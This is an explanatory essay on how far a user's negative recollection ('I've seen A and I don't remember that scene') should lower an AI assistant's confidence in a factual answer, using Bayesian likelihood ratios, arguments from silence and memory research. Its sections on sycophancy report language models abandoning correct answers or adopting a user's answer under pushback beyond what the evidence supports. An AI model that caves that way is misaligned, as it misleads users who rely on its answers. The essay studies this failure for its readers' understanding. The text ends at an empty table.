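# When a User's "I Don't Remember That" Should Change an AI Assistant's Answer

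## What is at issue when a user says "I don't remember that"?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce plausible continuations of the text they are given. People ask these assistants factual questions and often dispute the answers. Some users can point to a document, while others object from memory because they were at the event or read the book and the answer does not fit what they recall. Some objections from memory are negative recollections, in which a user says they do not remember something and offers this as a reason to doubt that it happened or exists. This is unusual evidence because it reports only the absence of a memory, and it is not obvious how much weight an assistant that had reasons for its answer should give it.

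A user's friend might describe a scene from a film but not remember the title. The user passes the description on to the assistant and asks which film it is. The assistant answers film A. The user replies, "I've seen A and I don't remember that scene," and names no other film.

If the scene is in A and the assistant withdraws its answer, the user leaves without the right title. But the assistant has only text about the film to go on, and if it insists on a scene that is not in A, it wrongly contradicts someone who has watched the film.

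### What users say when they object

The user could have objected in other ways, and these differ in what they give the assistant to work with.

| Kind of objection | Example | What it gives the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported pushback | "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" | Disagreement alone |
| Negative recollection | "I've seen A and I don't remember that scene." | A viewing of the film, and no memory of the scene |
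| Flat denial | "That scene isn't in A." | A conclusion without its grounds |
| Replacement answer | "No, that scene is from B." | A specific alternative to compare with A |
| Personal-experience correction | "I watched A again on Sunday to look for it, and it never came up." | An account of what the user did and saw, which the assistant cannot check |
| Correction with checkable evidence | "Here is the published screenplay of A. There's no such scene." | A text that the assistant can read |

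The kinds overlap. "I've seen A" is a claim about the user's past, so the reply in the film example also relies on personal experience. But the user who watched the film again on Sunday reports what it showed, while the user in the example reports only not remembering something. Users also combine the kinds, as in "I don't remember that, I think it's from B."

Experiments give a practical reason for distinguishing these kinds of objection. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) found that when an otherwise bare objection also named an answer, models ended up giving the user's answer more often, by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points depending on the model and task. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) used short moral stories to test leading models with both kinds of objection. The models most easily swayed by a stated opposite opinion were mostly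 not the ones most easily swayed by a mere challenge. How well a model resists one kind of objection is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to another.

Much of the research works with two extremes. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) contrasts pressure messages, which assert disagreement without new information, with evidence messages, which supply some. In the paper's example of an evidence message, a model has named Tchaikovsky as the composer of a violin concerto, the user supplies a reference note about Max Bruch's Violin Concerto No. 1, and the model changes its answer to Bruch. "I don't remember that" fits neither type well. It gives the assistant new information, that someone who saw the film doesn't remember the scene, but it supplies neither a text to read nor a better answer.

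### A missing memory and a missing scene

A user who says "I don't remember that scene" is describing their own memory. They know what they remember about as well as anyone could, so the assistant can believe them unless they are joking or lying. To conclude that the scene isn't in the film, the user must also assume that they would remember it if it were. Users seldom state this assumption, and an assistant can doubt it while fully accepting that they don't remember the scene.

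Not remembering something is different from denying it. Someone can sensibly say, "I don't remember it, but I suppose it's in there," but not, "It isn't in there, but I suppose it is."

Psychologists who study autobiographical memory make much the same distinction, between remembering an event and believing that it happened. *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust* gives the example of a first birthday, which people firmly believe was celebrated but don't remember; *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* uses one's own birth. *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* describes a nested model, due to Scoboria, Mazzoni, Kirsch and Relyea, in which people believe that whatever they remember happened, and find plausible whatever they believe happened. The reverse need not hold, so a person can believe in an event without remembering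 it. Participants' ratings of ten possible childhood events supported the model, although later work has found people who vividly remember events they no longer believe happened. These studies concern events in a person's own life, but watching a scene is such an event, so the user may well have watched this one and kept no memory of it.

The distinction is easy to lose in conversation because a user who simply doesn't remember a scene may say "That scene isn't in A." This is a stronger claim than "I don't remember it", but it rests on the same evidence. In the film example, the user is also relying only on the friend's description to identify the scene. If the friend described it badly, the user could remember the scene well and still not recognise it from the description.

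### Degrees of belief

Working out how far an objection should move an answer requires a way to measure belief. The usual starting point is that beliefs vary in strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls these strengths degrees of belief, or credences. A credence is a number between 0 and 1 that behaves like a probability, so a credence of 0.8 that the scene comes from A goes with a credence of 0.2 that it does not. The credence before new evidence is the prior, and the credence afterwards is the posterior.

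Bayes' rule connects the two. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability that the claim is false, so that a credence of 0.8 makes odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. The evidence enters through the likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) shows, the rule then comes down to one multiplication:

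odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using invented figures, that the assistant's credence in A is 0.8 and the user replies only "Are you sure?" Suppose also that users say this after 20 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.4, or one half, so the odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1 and the credence falls from 0.8 to about 0.67. The size of the change depends on how often users question right answers compared with wrong ones. If they questioned both equally often, the ratio would be 1 and the credence would stay at 0.8, however forcefully the user objected.

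The prior matters as much as the evidence. The *Bayes' Theorem* entry gives the example of a randomly chosen American alive at the start of 2000. Fewer than one American in a hundred died that year, so learning that this person was 75 or older multiplies the odds that they died during the year by about ten but raises the probability to only about 8 per cent. Similarly, a user's objection can be good evidence against an answer and still leave that answer the most probable one. How much a missing memory should change the odds depends on how likely the user was to remember the scene, which takes some work to estimate.

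*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) uses "beliefs" to mean the probabilities a model states when someone asks for them, and makes no assumption about what goes on inside the model. That definition is enough here, since an assistant's users have only its stated answers and stated confidence to go on. *BASIL* also points out that a user's opinion is itself evidence, so a model that shifts after hearing it may be behaving rationally.

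Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, use Bayes' rule as a standard for judging a change of answer, without assuming that models compute it. They add that the quantities it requires are usually unknown in ordinary conversation. For example, we don't know how often people who have seen A forget a given scene. The rule is still useful because it specifies which quantities to estimate.

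### Where the assistant's answer comes from

Shapira and colleagues describe a model's answer to a factual question as depending on the knowledge encoded in its parameters and the information in its context. The parameters are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts. The context is the text the model is working from, which includes the conversation so far and any documents or search results in it. In the film example, training may have included reviews and plot summaries that associate such a scene with A. That association and the friend's description together produce the answer. The user's objection then becomes part of the context, so the next answer depends on it too.

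The model's prior can therefore be good or bad for reasons the user cannot see. Famous films are written about at length, while an obscure one may have only a single summary that omits the scene.

An assistant with a search tool may find a screenplay or detailed synopsis of film A. These sources usually won't show whether the user saw the film, which version they saw, or how closely they watched. Some assistants keep notes from earlier conversations, but a note that the user once mentioned seeing A only records what the user said. For most of what people say about their own past, the assistant has only the statement and whatever makes it more or less plausible.

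### Two opposite errors

Sycophancy ordinarily means flattering the powerful for gain, but researchers on language models have used the word for many things. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. Of the experts, 94.3 per cent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed substantially about which behaviours qualify. They reliably counted flattery and unwarranted praise as sycophantic, but were divided over subtler behaviour such as softening feedback or avoiding criticism. For disputes over facts, sycophancy can be defined narrowly as agreeing with a user more than the evidence warrants. Shapira and colleagues similarly describe factual sycophancy as a failure in which the user's assertion gets more weight than its support justifies.

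Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose three necessary conditions for sycophancy, so agreement alone does not qualify. The user gives a cue, such as a belief or an objection; the response shifts toward the cue; and the shift makes the response worse grounded, worse calibrated or otherwise less sound as a judgment. In the film example, the user's reply is the cue, and "You're right, it must be another film" would be the shift. Whether that shift makes the response less sound depends on how strong the user's reply is as evidence, which has to be judged before the definition can be applied.

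Stubbornness, the opposite error, is keeping an answer despite good evidence against it. Evaluations have covered it less, but some include it. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns of conversation, penalizes a model both for reversing under pressure without new reasons and for failing to update when genuine new reasons appear.

After pushback, an assistant caves if it abandons a correct answer and self-corrects if it replaces a wrong answer with the right one. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) measures caving as the share of initially right answers that turn wrong (the cave rate) and self-correction as the share of initially wrong answers that turn right (the correction rate).

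Neither term depends on whether the change was reasonable. Warranted updating is changing an answer because the new information is good evidence. Shapira and colleagues insist on judging it by the support available at the time, since good evidence sometimes favours a wrong answer and a groundless assertion is sometimes true. Suppose the scene does appear in A, but only in a version released years later, and the user knows the original almost by heart. An assistant that drops A because of that user's objection has caved, though its reasoning may have been sound. An assistant that gives up a wrong answer merely because the user sounded annoyed has corrected itself by luck.

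Many experiments have reported a single figure, the share of answers that change after an objection. Huang and Zhang point out that this figure counts corrections and capitulations alike. The clearest example is *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), which tested models that newer ones have since replaced and classed 58.19 per cent of cases as sycophantic. In about three quarters of those cases (43.52 per cent of the total), the model had changed to a right answer, and in the rest (14.66 per cent of the total) to a wrong one.

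Lee gives a formula for the net effect. Let *a* be the share of questions the model answers correctly at first, *k* the cave rate and *c* the correction rate. Pushback then changes accuracy by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

and it helps whenever *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). One of Lee's runs put 1,000 multiple-choice questions to Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and challenged every answer with a bare expression of doubt. The model had 660 answers right at the outset. It abandoned about 90 of those and repaired about 147 of the 340 wrong ones, so accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Someone who counted only changes would have seen well over two hundred answers give way under an objection with no content, and might have concluded that the model was hopelessly pliable.

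A low count can also mislead. When Lee made another small model, OLMo-2 7B, give its second answer with no room to reason, it never changed an answer, so its cave rate and correction rate were both zero. Huang and Zhang add that models change some answers when they answer again without any objection. One model did this in up to 26 per cent of cases on some arithmetic problems, so Huang and Zhang subtract the changes that occur without pushback.

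Even a careful count of both rates misses changes in confidence. If an assistant's confidence in A drops from 0.8 to 0.67, it still answers A, so its answer is counted the same as if it had ignored the user.

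## How much should a missing memory lower belief when no other answer is offered?

When a user says "I've seen A and I don't remember that scene", the assistant should usually lower its confidence that A is the right answer. The user's statement is strong evidence against A if they would almost certainly have remembered the scene, but very weak evidence if they forget most of what they watch.

### The likelihood ratio of a missing memory

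Let *r* be the probability that the user remembers the scene if it is in A. Let *f* be the probability of a false memory, meaning that the user seems to remember the scene from A although it isn't there. If the scene is in A, the probability that the user has no memory of it is 1 − *r*. If it isn't in A, the probability is 1 − *f*. The likelihood ratio of the negative recollection is the first divided by the second:

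(1 − *r*)/(1 − *f*)

Not every user who doesn't remember the scene will say so. But if such users are equally likely to say so whether or not the scene is in A, that probability multiplies both the top and bottom of the fraction and cancels out.

The user can remember the scene only if they noticed it and can still recall it. Suppose 80 per cent of viewers like this one notice the scene, and 75 per cent of those who notice it could still recall it now. Then *r* is 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. These figures are invented, and real ones vary with the viewer, the scene and the time since viewing.

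Suppose also that *f* is 0.05. The ratio is then 0.4/0.95, or about 0.42. If the assistant began with a credence of 0.90 in A, its odds fall from 9:1 to about 3.8:1 and its credence to 0.79. The assistant should be noticeably less sure, but A is still nearly four times as likely to be right as wrong.

If the same words come from someone who has watched the film many times and has an *r* of 0.95, the ratio is 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. The odds fall from 9:1 to 9:19 and the credence to 0.32, so A is probably wrong.

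The ratio is most sensitive to *r* when *r* is high. Raising *r* from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the chance that the user would miss the scene, and so halves the ratio, while raising it from 0.40 to 0.45 barely changes the ratio. The false-memory rate has little effect at any plausible value. With *r* at 0.6, raising *f* from 0.05 to 0.2 raises the final credence only from 0.79 to 0.82.

### Why remembering counts for more than not remembering

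If the user had instead said "Yes, I remember that scene from A", the likelihood ratio would have been *r*/*f* = 0.6/0.05 = 12. Starting from a credence of 0.5, that memory would raise A to 0.92. The missing memory would lower it only to 0.30, because it divides the odds by about 2.4. A reported memory is stronger evidence than a missing one because people often forget real scenes but rarely make scenes up.

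Medical tests often behave in the same way, and *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) uses them as a model. A test's sensitivity, *r* in the film example, is the chance that it detects something that is there. Its selectivity, 1 − *f*, is the chance that it finds nothing when nothing is there. If a test does better than chance and the starting odds are even, a positive result is more convincing than a negative one whenever selectivity exceeds sensitivity. The two results are equally convincing when selectivity and sensitivity are equal, as they are for the viewer with an *r* of 0.95, whose memory of the film would multiply the odds by 19 and whose lack of one divides them by 19.

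False memories weaken the evidence from remembering much more than the evidence from not remembering. If *f* rises from 0.05 to 0.2, the ratio for remembering drops from 12 to 3. *Inference from absence* (Wallach, 2019) describes a similar problem with stray objects in archaeology. Erosion and human activity move objects between layers, so excavators often discount a lone find. For example, one bone fragment from a lower layer in the Araba valley did not persuade archaeologists to date the arrival of domesticated camels earlier.

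Hahn and colleagues also tested how people judge such arguments. In their first experiment, 73 people read short dialogues and rated how convinced a character should be, from 0 to 10. Arguments that something was true averaged 4.53, slightly above the 4.27 for arguments that it was not. The reliability of the source mattered much more, with averages of 5.58 for the more reliable sources and 3.21 for the less reliable ones. Participants therefore gave weight to negative arguments, and much more weight when the source was reliable.

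### When an absence is evidence at all

In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (2004), Oaksford and Hahn conclude that the arguments from ignorance listed as fallacies in logic textbooks are weak rather than unsound. They hold that the strength of such an argument depends on its premises and conclusion, and that its form does not settle the matter. Hahn and colleagues compare "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" with an argument that scientists use routinely, that a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects. On this account, the slogan popularised by Carl Sagan, that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, is not always true. If it were, the likelihood ratio of a missing memory would always be 1 and the assistant could ignore it.

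The philosopher Douglas Walton identified the premise that makes the better arguments work: if the claim were true, I would have evidence for it. Add that I have no such evidence, and it follows that the claim is false. For a film viewer, the premise would be that they would certainly remember the scene, which is rarely true of anyone. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, therefore replaces certainty with probability. He shows that failing to find evidence lowers the probability of a hypothesis under three assumptions:

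- The reasoner is not already certain of the hypothesis.
- The evidence is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.
- The reasoner takes account of everything else they know.

Stephens gives the example of a cabin in the snow. Seeing no bear tracks is evidence that no bear has visited, but only for someone who has looked outside, since a person who never looks will see no tracks whether or not a bear came. It also isn't evidence if a friend staying at the cabin always covers up the tracks.

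In the film example, the second assumption means that *r* is greater than *f*. A user who has never watched A doesn't remember the scene either, but for them both *r* and *f* are close to zero, so the ratio is close to 1. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) applies the same reasoning to Bertrand Russell's imaginary teapot in orbit around the Sun, which is too small for anyone on Earth to detect, so we would lack evidence of it whether or not it existed. The user's objection therefore depends on the words "I've seen A", which give the assistant a reason to think *r* is well above zero. Stephens's friend with the bear tracks also has a counterpart. If the user watched a television version that was edited to remove any such scene, they would have no memory of it whether or not the film contained it.

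Stephens acknowledges that his argument doesn't establish how far belief should move. Some sources are so complete that a missing entry nearly settles the matter. In Walton's example, if a railway timetable doesn't list Hatfield, the train doesn't stop there. Walton calls this completeness epistemic closure, and Hahn and colleagues treat it as a matter of degree. In their example, the organiser of a staff picnic reports that Smith hasn't said he isn't coming. The report is no evidence that Smith is coming if nobody has replied, but it becomes stronger evidence as more people reply, and once everyone has, it shows that he is coming. A viewer's memory of a film is also partly complete, and *r* measures how complete it is.

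### Coverage and silence

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg developed a related idea for news and testimony. People often dismiss surprising claims by thinking *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*, which is the title of his 2011 chapter. This is reasonable when they have what Goldberg calls coverage, meaning their sources would reliably have discovered the fact and passed it on. *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure* (Hundleby, 2021) treats coverage as a special case of Walton's closure.

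*The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) adapts Goldberg's five conditions to sources such as eyesight. The person must rely on a source, and that source must reliably cover the matter in question. Enough time must have passed for a report to arrive. The source must have given no report, and the person must be able to receive one. Memory can be made to fit most of these conditions by treating the viewing as the source and the ability to recall it as a kind of receptivity. The time condition doesn't fit, because news of an event becomes more likely to reach someone as the weeks pass, whereas a memory of a film becomes less likely to survive.

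Coverage can be good for one fact and poor for another from the same source. In *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, Levy (2026) discusses how far ordinary people can rely on hearing about changes in expert opinion. They would hear if climate scientists abandoned the broad outlines of their view, but probably not if the estimated warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide moved from 2.5–4 degrees to 2.45–3.98 degrees. Similarly, a viewer who would certainly remember that the hero dies may have no coverage of a brief exchange in a lift. So *r* has to be the chance of remembering this scene, not a single figure for how well someone remembers the film.

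People also misjudge their own coverage. Goldberg's newspaper piece *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage* describes telling a friend that extreme world poverty had fallen significantly over two decades. The friend confidently denied it because he thought he would have heard, but the fall had received relatively little news coverage. Levy points out that people may not be able to tell from the inside whether they really have the coverage they rely on. A user who adds "I'd definitely remember something like that" has given the assistant an estimate of *r* that can be wrong.

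Historians have long debated such estimates under the name "argument from silence". Milstead, in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, cites the New Testament scholar Bart Ehrman, who infers from the silence of Mark's gospel that its author did not believe in Jesus's pre-existence or virgin birth. Ehrman reasons that he would surely have mentioned either belief if he had held it, so the argument depends on how likely that mention was. The philosopher Timothy McGrew divides the argument into steps, much as *r* divides into noticing and recalling. The author must have noticed the fact and recorded it, and the record must have survived to reach historians. Milstead reports that, starting from a credence of 0.5 that the event did not occur, silence raises the credence to 0.79 if each step has a probability of 0.9, but to less than 0.6 if each has a probability of 0.67. Silence in old documents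 is usually weak evidence because several fairly likely steps can still be unlikely to all happen.

Archaeologists give more weight to finding nothing. In the early 1930s, Judith Marquet-Krause excavated Et-Tell in Palestine, which scholars generally identified with the biblical city of Ai. She reported no remains from the Middle or Late Bronze Age, and many scholars concluded that the conquest of Ai described in the Book of Joshua had not happened. Wallach defends such inferences with a formula that inverts this section's ratio to measure support for absence. Allowing a one-in-ten chance of a stray trace, finding nothing multiplies the odds of absence by only 1.1 for a fossil search with a one-in-ten chance of detecting a trace that exists, and by nearly 5 for a careful excavation with an 80 per cent chance. On the same scale, the figure for the film viewer with an *r* of 0.6 is 2.4.

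### Lower confidence and a different answer

So far the calculation has compared A with everything else taken together. An assistant asked to name a film has to compare A with particular rivals. Suppose its credences are 0.7 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C, and the user says only that they have seen A and don't remember the scene. If the scene is in A, the probability of this missing memory is 0.4. If it is in B or C, the probability is 0.95. Multiplying each credence by the matching probability gives

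- A: 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28
- B: 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19
- C: 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095

These add up to 0.565, and dividing each by that total makes them sum to 1 again. A is then about 0.50, B 0.34 and C 0.17. The assistant should be much less confident in A than before, but A is still its best answer because B and C are less probable. It could tell the user that A is now about as likely to be wrong as right, and that it has no better suggestion.

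The table gives the results for other values of *r*, with *f* at 0.05 throughout. The second column starts from a credence of 0.90 in A, and the last two columns use the three-film example.

| Chance of remembering (*r*) | A, starting from 0.90 | A, starting from 0.70 | B, starting from 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
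| 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.59 |

B becomes more likely than A when *r* passes about 0.73. Below that, the missing memory should lower the assistant's confidence but not change its answer. At an *r* of 0.7, for example, A has a credence of only 0.42, but it is still more likely than B, at 0.38. An assistant that drops any answer once it is more likely wrong than right will sometimes replace it with a worse one.

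The missing memory also doesn't help choose between B and C. B remains twice as probable as C, whatever the value of *r*, because the probability that A loses goes to the other answers in proportion to their earlier probabilities.

This assumes that the user's reply has no bearing on B or C. But the user may have seen those films too, and would probably have said so if they remembered the scene from one of them. What people leave out can be evidence, as Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) showed in *Damned by Faint Praise*. They gave students an application to study mathematics, and some then read a reference that said only that the applicant was punctual and tried to look smart. When the reference came from the applicant's maths teacher, the students' ratings of him fell, because the teacher could have praised his mathematics but didn't. When it came from a tutor who met him once a term, it had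 no reliable effect.

Suppose the user has seen all three films, has a 0.6 probability of remembering the scene from the film that contains it, and would say so if they did. They report no memory of it from any of them. Whichever film the scene is in, the user has forgotten it from that film and hasn't falsely remembered it from the other two. Their report is equally probable in all three cases, so the probability that the scene is from A stays at 0.7. But the report makes it more likely that the scene comes from a film the assistant hasn't considered. So whether "I don't remember it from A" counts against A in particular depends partly on what else the user has watched.

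### When the user names another film

Suppose the assistant has its original credences of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the user replies, "No, that scene is from B." However firmly the user says it, this reply can move the assistant much further than a missing memory, because a mistaken user would be unlikely to name B in particular. Suppose that users who name a film are right 60 per cent of the time, and that their mistakes are spread evenly over the nine other films. If the scene is from B, the probability that the user names B is 0.6. If it is from A or C, the user must have made a mistake and also picked B out of nine possible wrong answers, which has a probability of 0.4/9, or about 0.044.

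Naming B therefore multiplies the odds of B against A by 0.6/0.044, or 13.5. A started out 3.5 times as probable as B, so B overtakes it, and B's credence rises to about 0.77. The user's answer has this much effect, even though the user is only 60 per cent accurate, because a mistaken user would probably have named a film other than B.

The result changes if users often mistake A for B, for example because the two films share a lead actor or one is a remake of the other. Suppose users name B 30 per cent of the time when the scene is really from A. The odds of B against A then only double, which is not enough to make B more likely than A.

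| Film | Before the reply | User names B, mistakes scattered | User names B, often confused with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

With these figures, B becomes more likely than A unless users name B more than about 17 per cent of the time when the right answer is A. An assistant that knows the two films may be able to estimate this rate by judging how likely people are to mix them up, even if it knows nothing about the user.

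A specific answer can also make little difference for other reasons. If the user had only two films to choose between, every mistake would produce the same wrong answer, so an answer from a user who is right 60 per cent of the time would multiply the odds by only 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If the assistant had just mentioned B as a possibility, the user may have picked up the suggestion. A very improbable film also remains improbable after the user names it. If the assistant had given the film one chance in a thousand, its credence would rise only to a little over 1 per cent, even if users' mistakes were scattered across different films. The assistant might still reasonably look the film up, because a named film, unlike a bare denial, gives it something to check.

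A user may also combine the two objections by saying, "I don't remember that in A, I think it's from B." Applying both calculations in full would count the same evidence twice. The user may name B partly because they don't remember the scene from A, and the 60 per cent figure already reflects how often people who reason that way are right.

Gupta and colleagues found that language models adopt a user's answer more often once the user has named it. This tendency is therefore a fault only when the models adopt the answer regardless of how likely it is to be mistaken.

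### Saying it again

Users often repeat themselves when a reply doesn't satisfy them. Suppose the assistant lowers its credence in A from 0.90 to 0.79 but keeps the answer, and the user says again, "I really don't remember that scene." If the assistant applied the ratio of 0.42 again, its credence would drop to 0.61, and if the user said it a third time, to 0.40. The assistant would then think A was probably wrong, even though the user had supplied nothing new.

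It is a mistake to treat a user's repeated denials as independent. The Secular Frontier's *The Argument from Silence, Part 2* (2012) explains that when a case rests on the silence of several ancient writers, each further silence counts only for what it adds once the earlier ones are known. Likewise, a second denial should be weighed by how probable it was given the first. A user who had no memory of the scene a minute ago will almost certainly still have none, whether or not the scene is in A, so the likelihood ratio for the second denial is very close to 1.

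The likelihood ratio for a second denial need not be exactly 1, because people sometimes recall things on a second try. Suppose a user who has forgotten a real scene has a 10 per cent chance of recalling it after a moment's thought, while a user who never saw it has a 1 per cent chance of forming a false memory. The second denial then has a ratio of 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91, and the credence that the scene is real falls from 0.79 to just under 0.78. Greater insistence would count for more only if users who insist are right more often than users who don't.

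If three people watched A separately, each with an *r* of 0.6, and none remembers the scene, their missing memories are independent evidence. Multiplying by the ratio three times is then correct, and A does fall to 0.40. If they watched it together on a channel that had cut the scene, that cut explains all three missing memories, so the second and third add little.

The same user can also supply new evidence by watching the film again and looking for the scene. They might have a 95 per cent chance of spotting it if it is there. If they still report nothing, and the chance of a false sighting is again 5 per cent, the credence falls from 0.79 to about 0.17. It falls even though their words may be almost the same as before, because the new report is based on another viewing.

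Relayed silence is weaker evidence than either. A user might say, "My sister loves that film and she's never mentioned a scene like that." The sister would have had to notice the scene, remember it and think it worth mentioning, and the user would have to remember her doing so. Milstead analyses a Victorian argument with this structure. Walter Cassels inferred that the early bishop Papias did not know John's gospel, because the historian Eusebius does not report Papias mentioning it. J. B. Lightfoot objected that this infers what one writer knew from another writer's silence. Milstead counts six steps, three for each man. If every step has a probability of 0.95, the silence still raises a credence of 0.5 in Cassels's conclusion to almost 0.79. If every step has a probability of 0.6, the credence barely changes.

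### What if nobody knows *r*?

All of these calculations need a value for *r*, and an assistant seldom has one. John Lange raised the historian's version of this objection in a 1966 article on the argument from silence, which Milstead discusses. Lange doubted that anyone could determine the probabilities, since a historical event may be the only one of its kind, leaving no similar cases in which to count how often a writer would have reported it. Michael Strevens, as Wallach explains, objects that when the probability of finding evidence depends on many background assumptions, people who make different assumptions will reach different values. He considers such evidence too subjective for science.

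Both objections apply to users' memories. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a typical viewer would remember a given scene after five years, and the assistant doesn't know whether this user is typical. The figures of 0.8 and 0.75 that produced an *r* of 0.6 could easily have been 0.6 and 0.5, which would have halved *r*.

Lange's objection is weaker for films than for ancient history, because thousands of people may have watched A and a researcher could ask a hundred of them whether they remember the scene. The objection is stronger when the user disputes something about their own life, such as whether a colleague said a particular thing at a meeting, because that happened once in front of a few people.

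Milstead's reply to Lange is to use a range, from the strongest value anyone could reasonably defend to the weakest. This is often enough to settle what the assistant should do. Suppose its credence in A starts at 0.90 and *r* can only be narrowed to between 0.3 and 0.8. Its credence should then end up between 0.87 and 0.65. Anywhere in that range, the assistant should be less confident than before but still treat A as probably right.

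A single step in the chain can limit *r*. Nobody can remember a scene they didn't notice, so *r* can't be higher than the chance of noticing. If the user says they had the film on while cooking, the assistant may judge that they had at most an even chance of noticing a short scene. Then *r* is at most 0.5, however good the user's memory is, and the missing memory cannot lower a credence of 0.90 below about 0.83.

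The assistant can also work backwards and ask how high *r* would have to be for the missing memory to make A more likely wrong than right. With *f* at 0.05, the answer depends on where it started:

| Credence in A before the objection | Value of *r* at which A falls to 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 0.60 | 0.37 |

An assistant that starts at 0.95 only needs to consider whether this user is one of the rare people who would almost never miss the scene. An assistant that starts at 0.60 should expect its belief in A to fall below 0.5 even if the user's memory is mediocre, although A may still be more probable than any single rival.

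Bounds on *r* don't always determine which answer is best. In the example with three films, B overtakes A when *r* passes 0.73. If the assistant can say only that *r* is between 0.3 and 0.8, it can't tell whether A is still the best answer without knowing more about how this user watched the film and how memorable the scene is.

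## When is "I don't remember it" good evidence?

People often conclude that something didn't happen because they don't remember it. For example, someone introduced to a new colleague can usually tell at once that they have never met. They infer this from having no memory of a meeting and from a rough sense of *r*, the chance that they would remember one if it had happened. Psychologists have studied how accurate that sense is, and courts have had to decide how much to trust it.

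### Knowing what one would remember

In *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, Mazor (2025) argues that people can judge something absent only if they know they would have noticed it if it were there. For example, a shopper looking for a durian, a fruit with an intense smell, smells nothing and starts to conclude that the shop has none. They then sniff a mandarin to check that their nose is working. The shopper learns nothing about the shop's stock from smelling the mandarin, but can now be more confident that there is no durian, because they know they would have smelled it.

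The same reasoning applies to memory, where psychologists call it negative recognition. In a typical experiment, people study a list, then see a mixture of old and new items and say which are which. Brown and colleagues, in an experiment that Mazor describes, used a list of names. People were especially confident about their own name, both in recognizing it when it had been on the list and in rejecting it when it hadn't. A better memory for one's own name explains only the first result. To reject the name confidently, people also had to know that they would have remembered it.

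*Memorability, Word Frequency and Negative Recognition* reports three experiments that tested this idea with confidence ratings. In two of them, a questionnaire first identified items memorable to each participant, such as the forenames of close relatives. When these names hadn't been on the list, participants rejected them more confidently than other names. They also rejected rare words more confidently than common ones.

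This pattern is called the mirror effect. The items that people recognise best when they were on the list are also the ones they reject best when they weren't. Mazor lists other cases, including the name of one's home town. People also get better at rejecting new items when they see the studied items for longer. If the disputed scene in film A is set in Leeds, a viewer who grew up there has better reason than most to trust their failure to remember it, and so does a viewer who has studied the film closely.

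But people can be wrong about what they would remember. In two experiments by Strack and colleagues, which Mazor also describes, one group was led to believe that common words are easier to remember than rare ones, and another group was led to believe the opposite. In a later test, the first group was more inclined to call common words new, and the second to call rare words new. Both groups were reasoning "I would have remembered this word", but they differed on which words they expected to remember. So a confident rejection shows that the person believes their *r* is high, and they may have picked up that belief from someone else.

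Asking people how memorable something is may not help much. Mazor reports that participants tend to rate common words as more memorable than rare ones, although rare words are easier to recognize. They do this even in conditions where their recognition judgments show the mirror effect. Those judgments draw on knowledge that they can't state. A user's immediate feeling that a scene is new may therefore be better evidence than their considered opinion that they would "definitely remember something like that".

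Comments about people's memory can also change what they say they remember. In *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust*, 622 people studied 40 pictures and took a recognition test. Researchers then falsely told some of them that they tended to remember things they hadn't seen, and in a second test they became more reluctant to say they recognized a picture. Others were told that they tended to forget things, and they became more willing to say they recognized one. The researchers couldn't confirm that the feedback worked by changing how much people trusted their memories, but it changed how readily they reported not remembering.

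### How often people miss real events

When an event leaves a written record, researchers can estimate *r* by asking the people concerned and counting how many report it. The U.S. Department of Justice published one such check as *San Jose Methods Test of Known Crime Victims* (1972). Department staff sampled victims from police files, and in January 1971 interviewers asked 394 of them about crimes they had suffered during 1970. The interviewers didn't know where the names had come from. About 74 per cent of the victims mentioned the crime in the police file.

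Other researchers have used medical records. *Validation of self-reported human papillomavirus vaccination in young adult men* (Chow, Fairley and colleagues, 2024) compares the answers of 1,665 men at a Melbourne clinic with the clinic's vaccination records. *Validity of Self-reported Hospital Admission in a Prospective Study* covers 563 people in Auckland and their hospital admissions over four years. *Health service utilization in IBD* covers 352 Canadians with inflammatory bowel disease and their hospital stays over one year.

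| Event on record | Share who reported it | Source |
|---|---|---|
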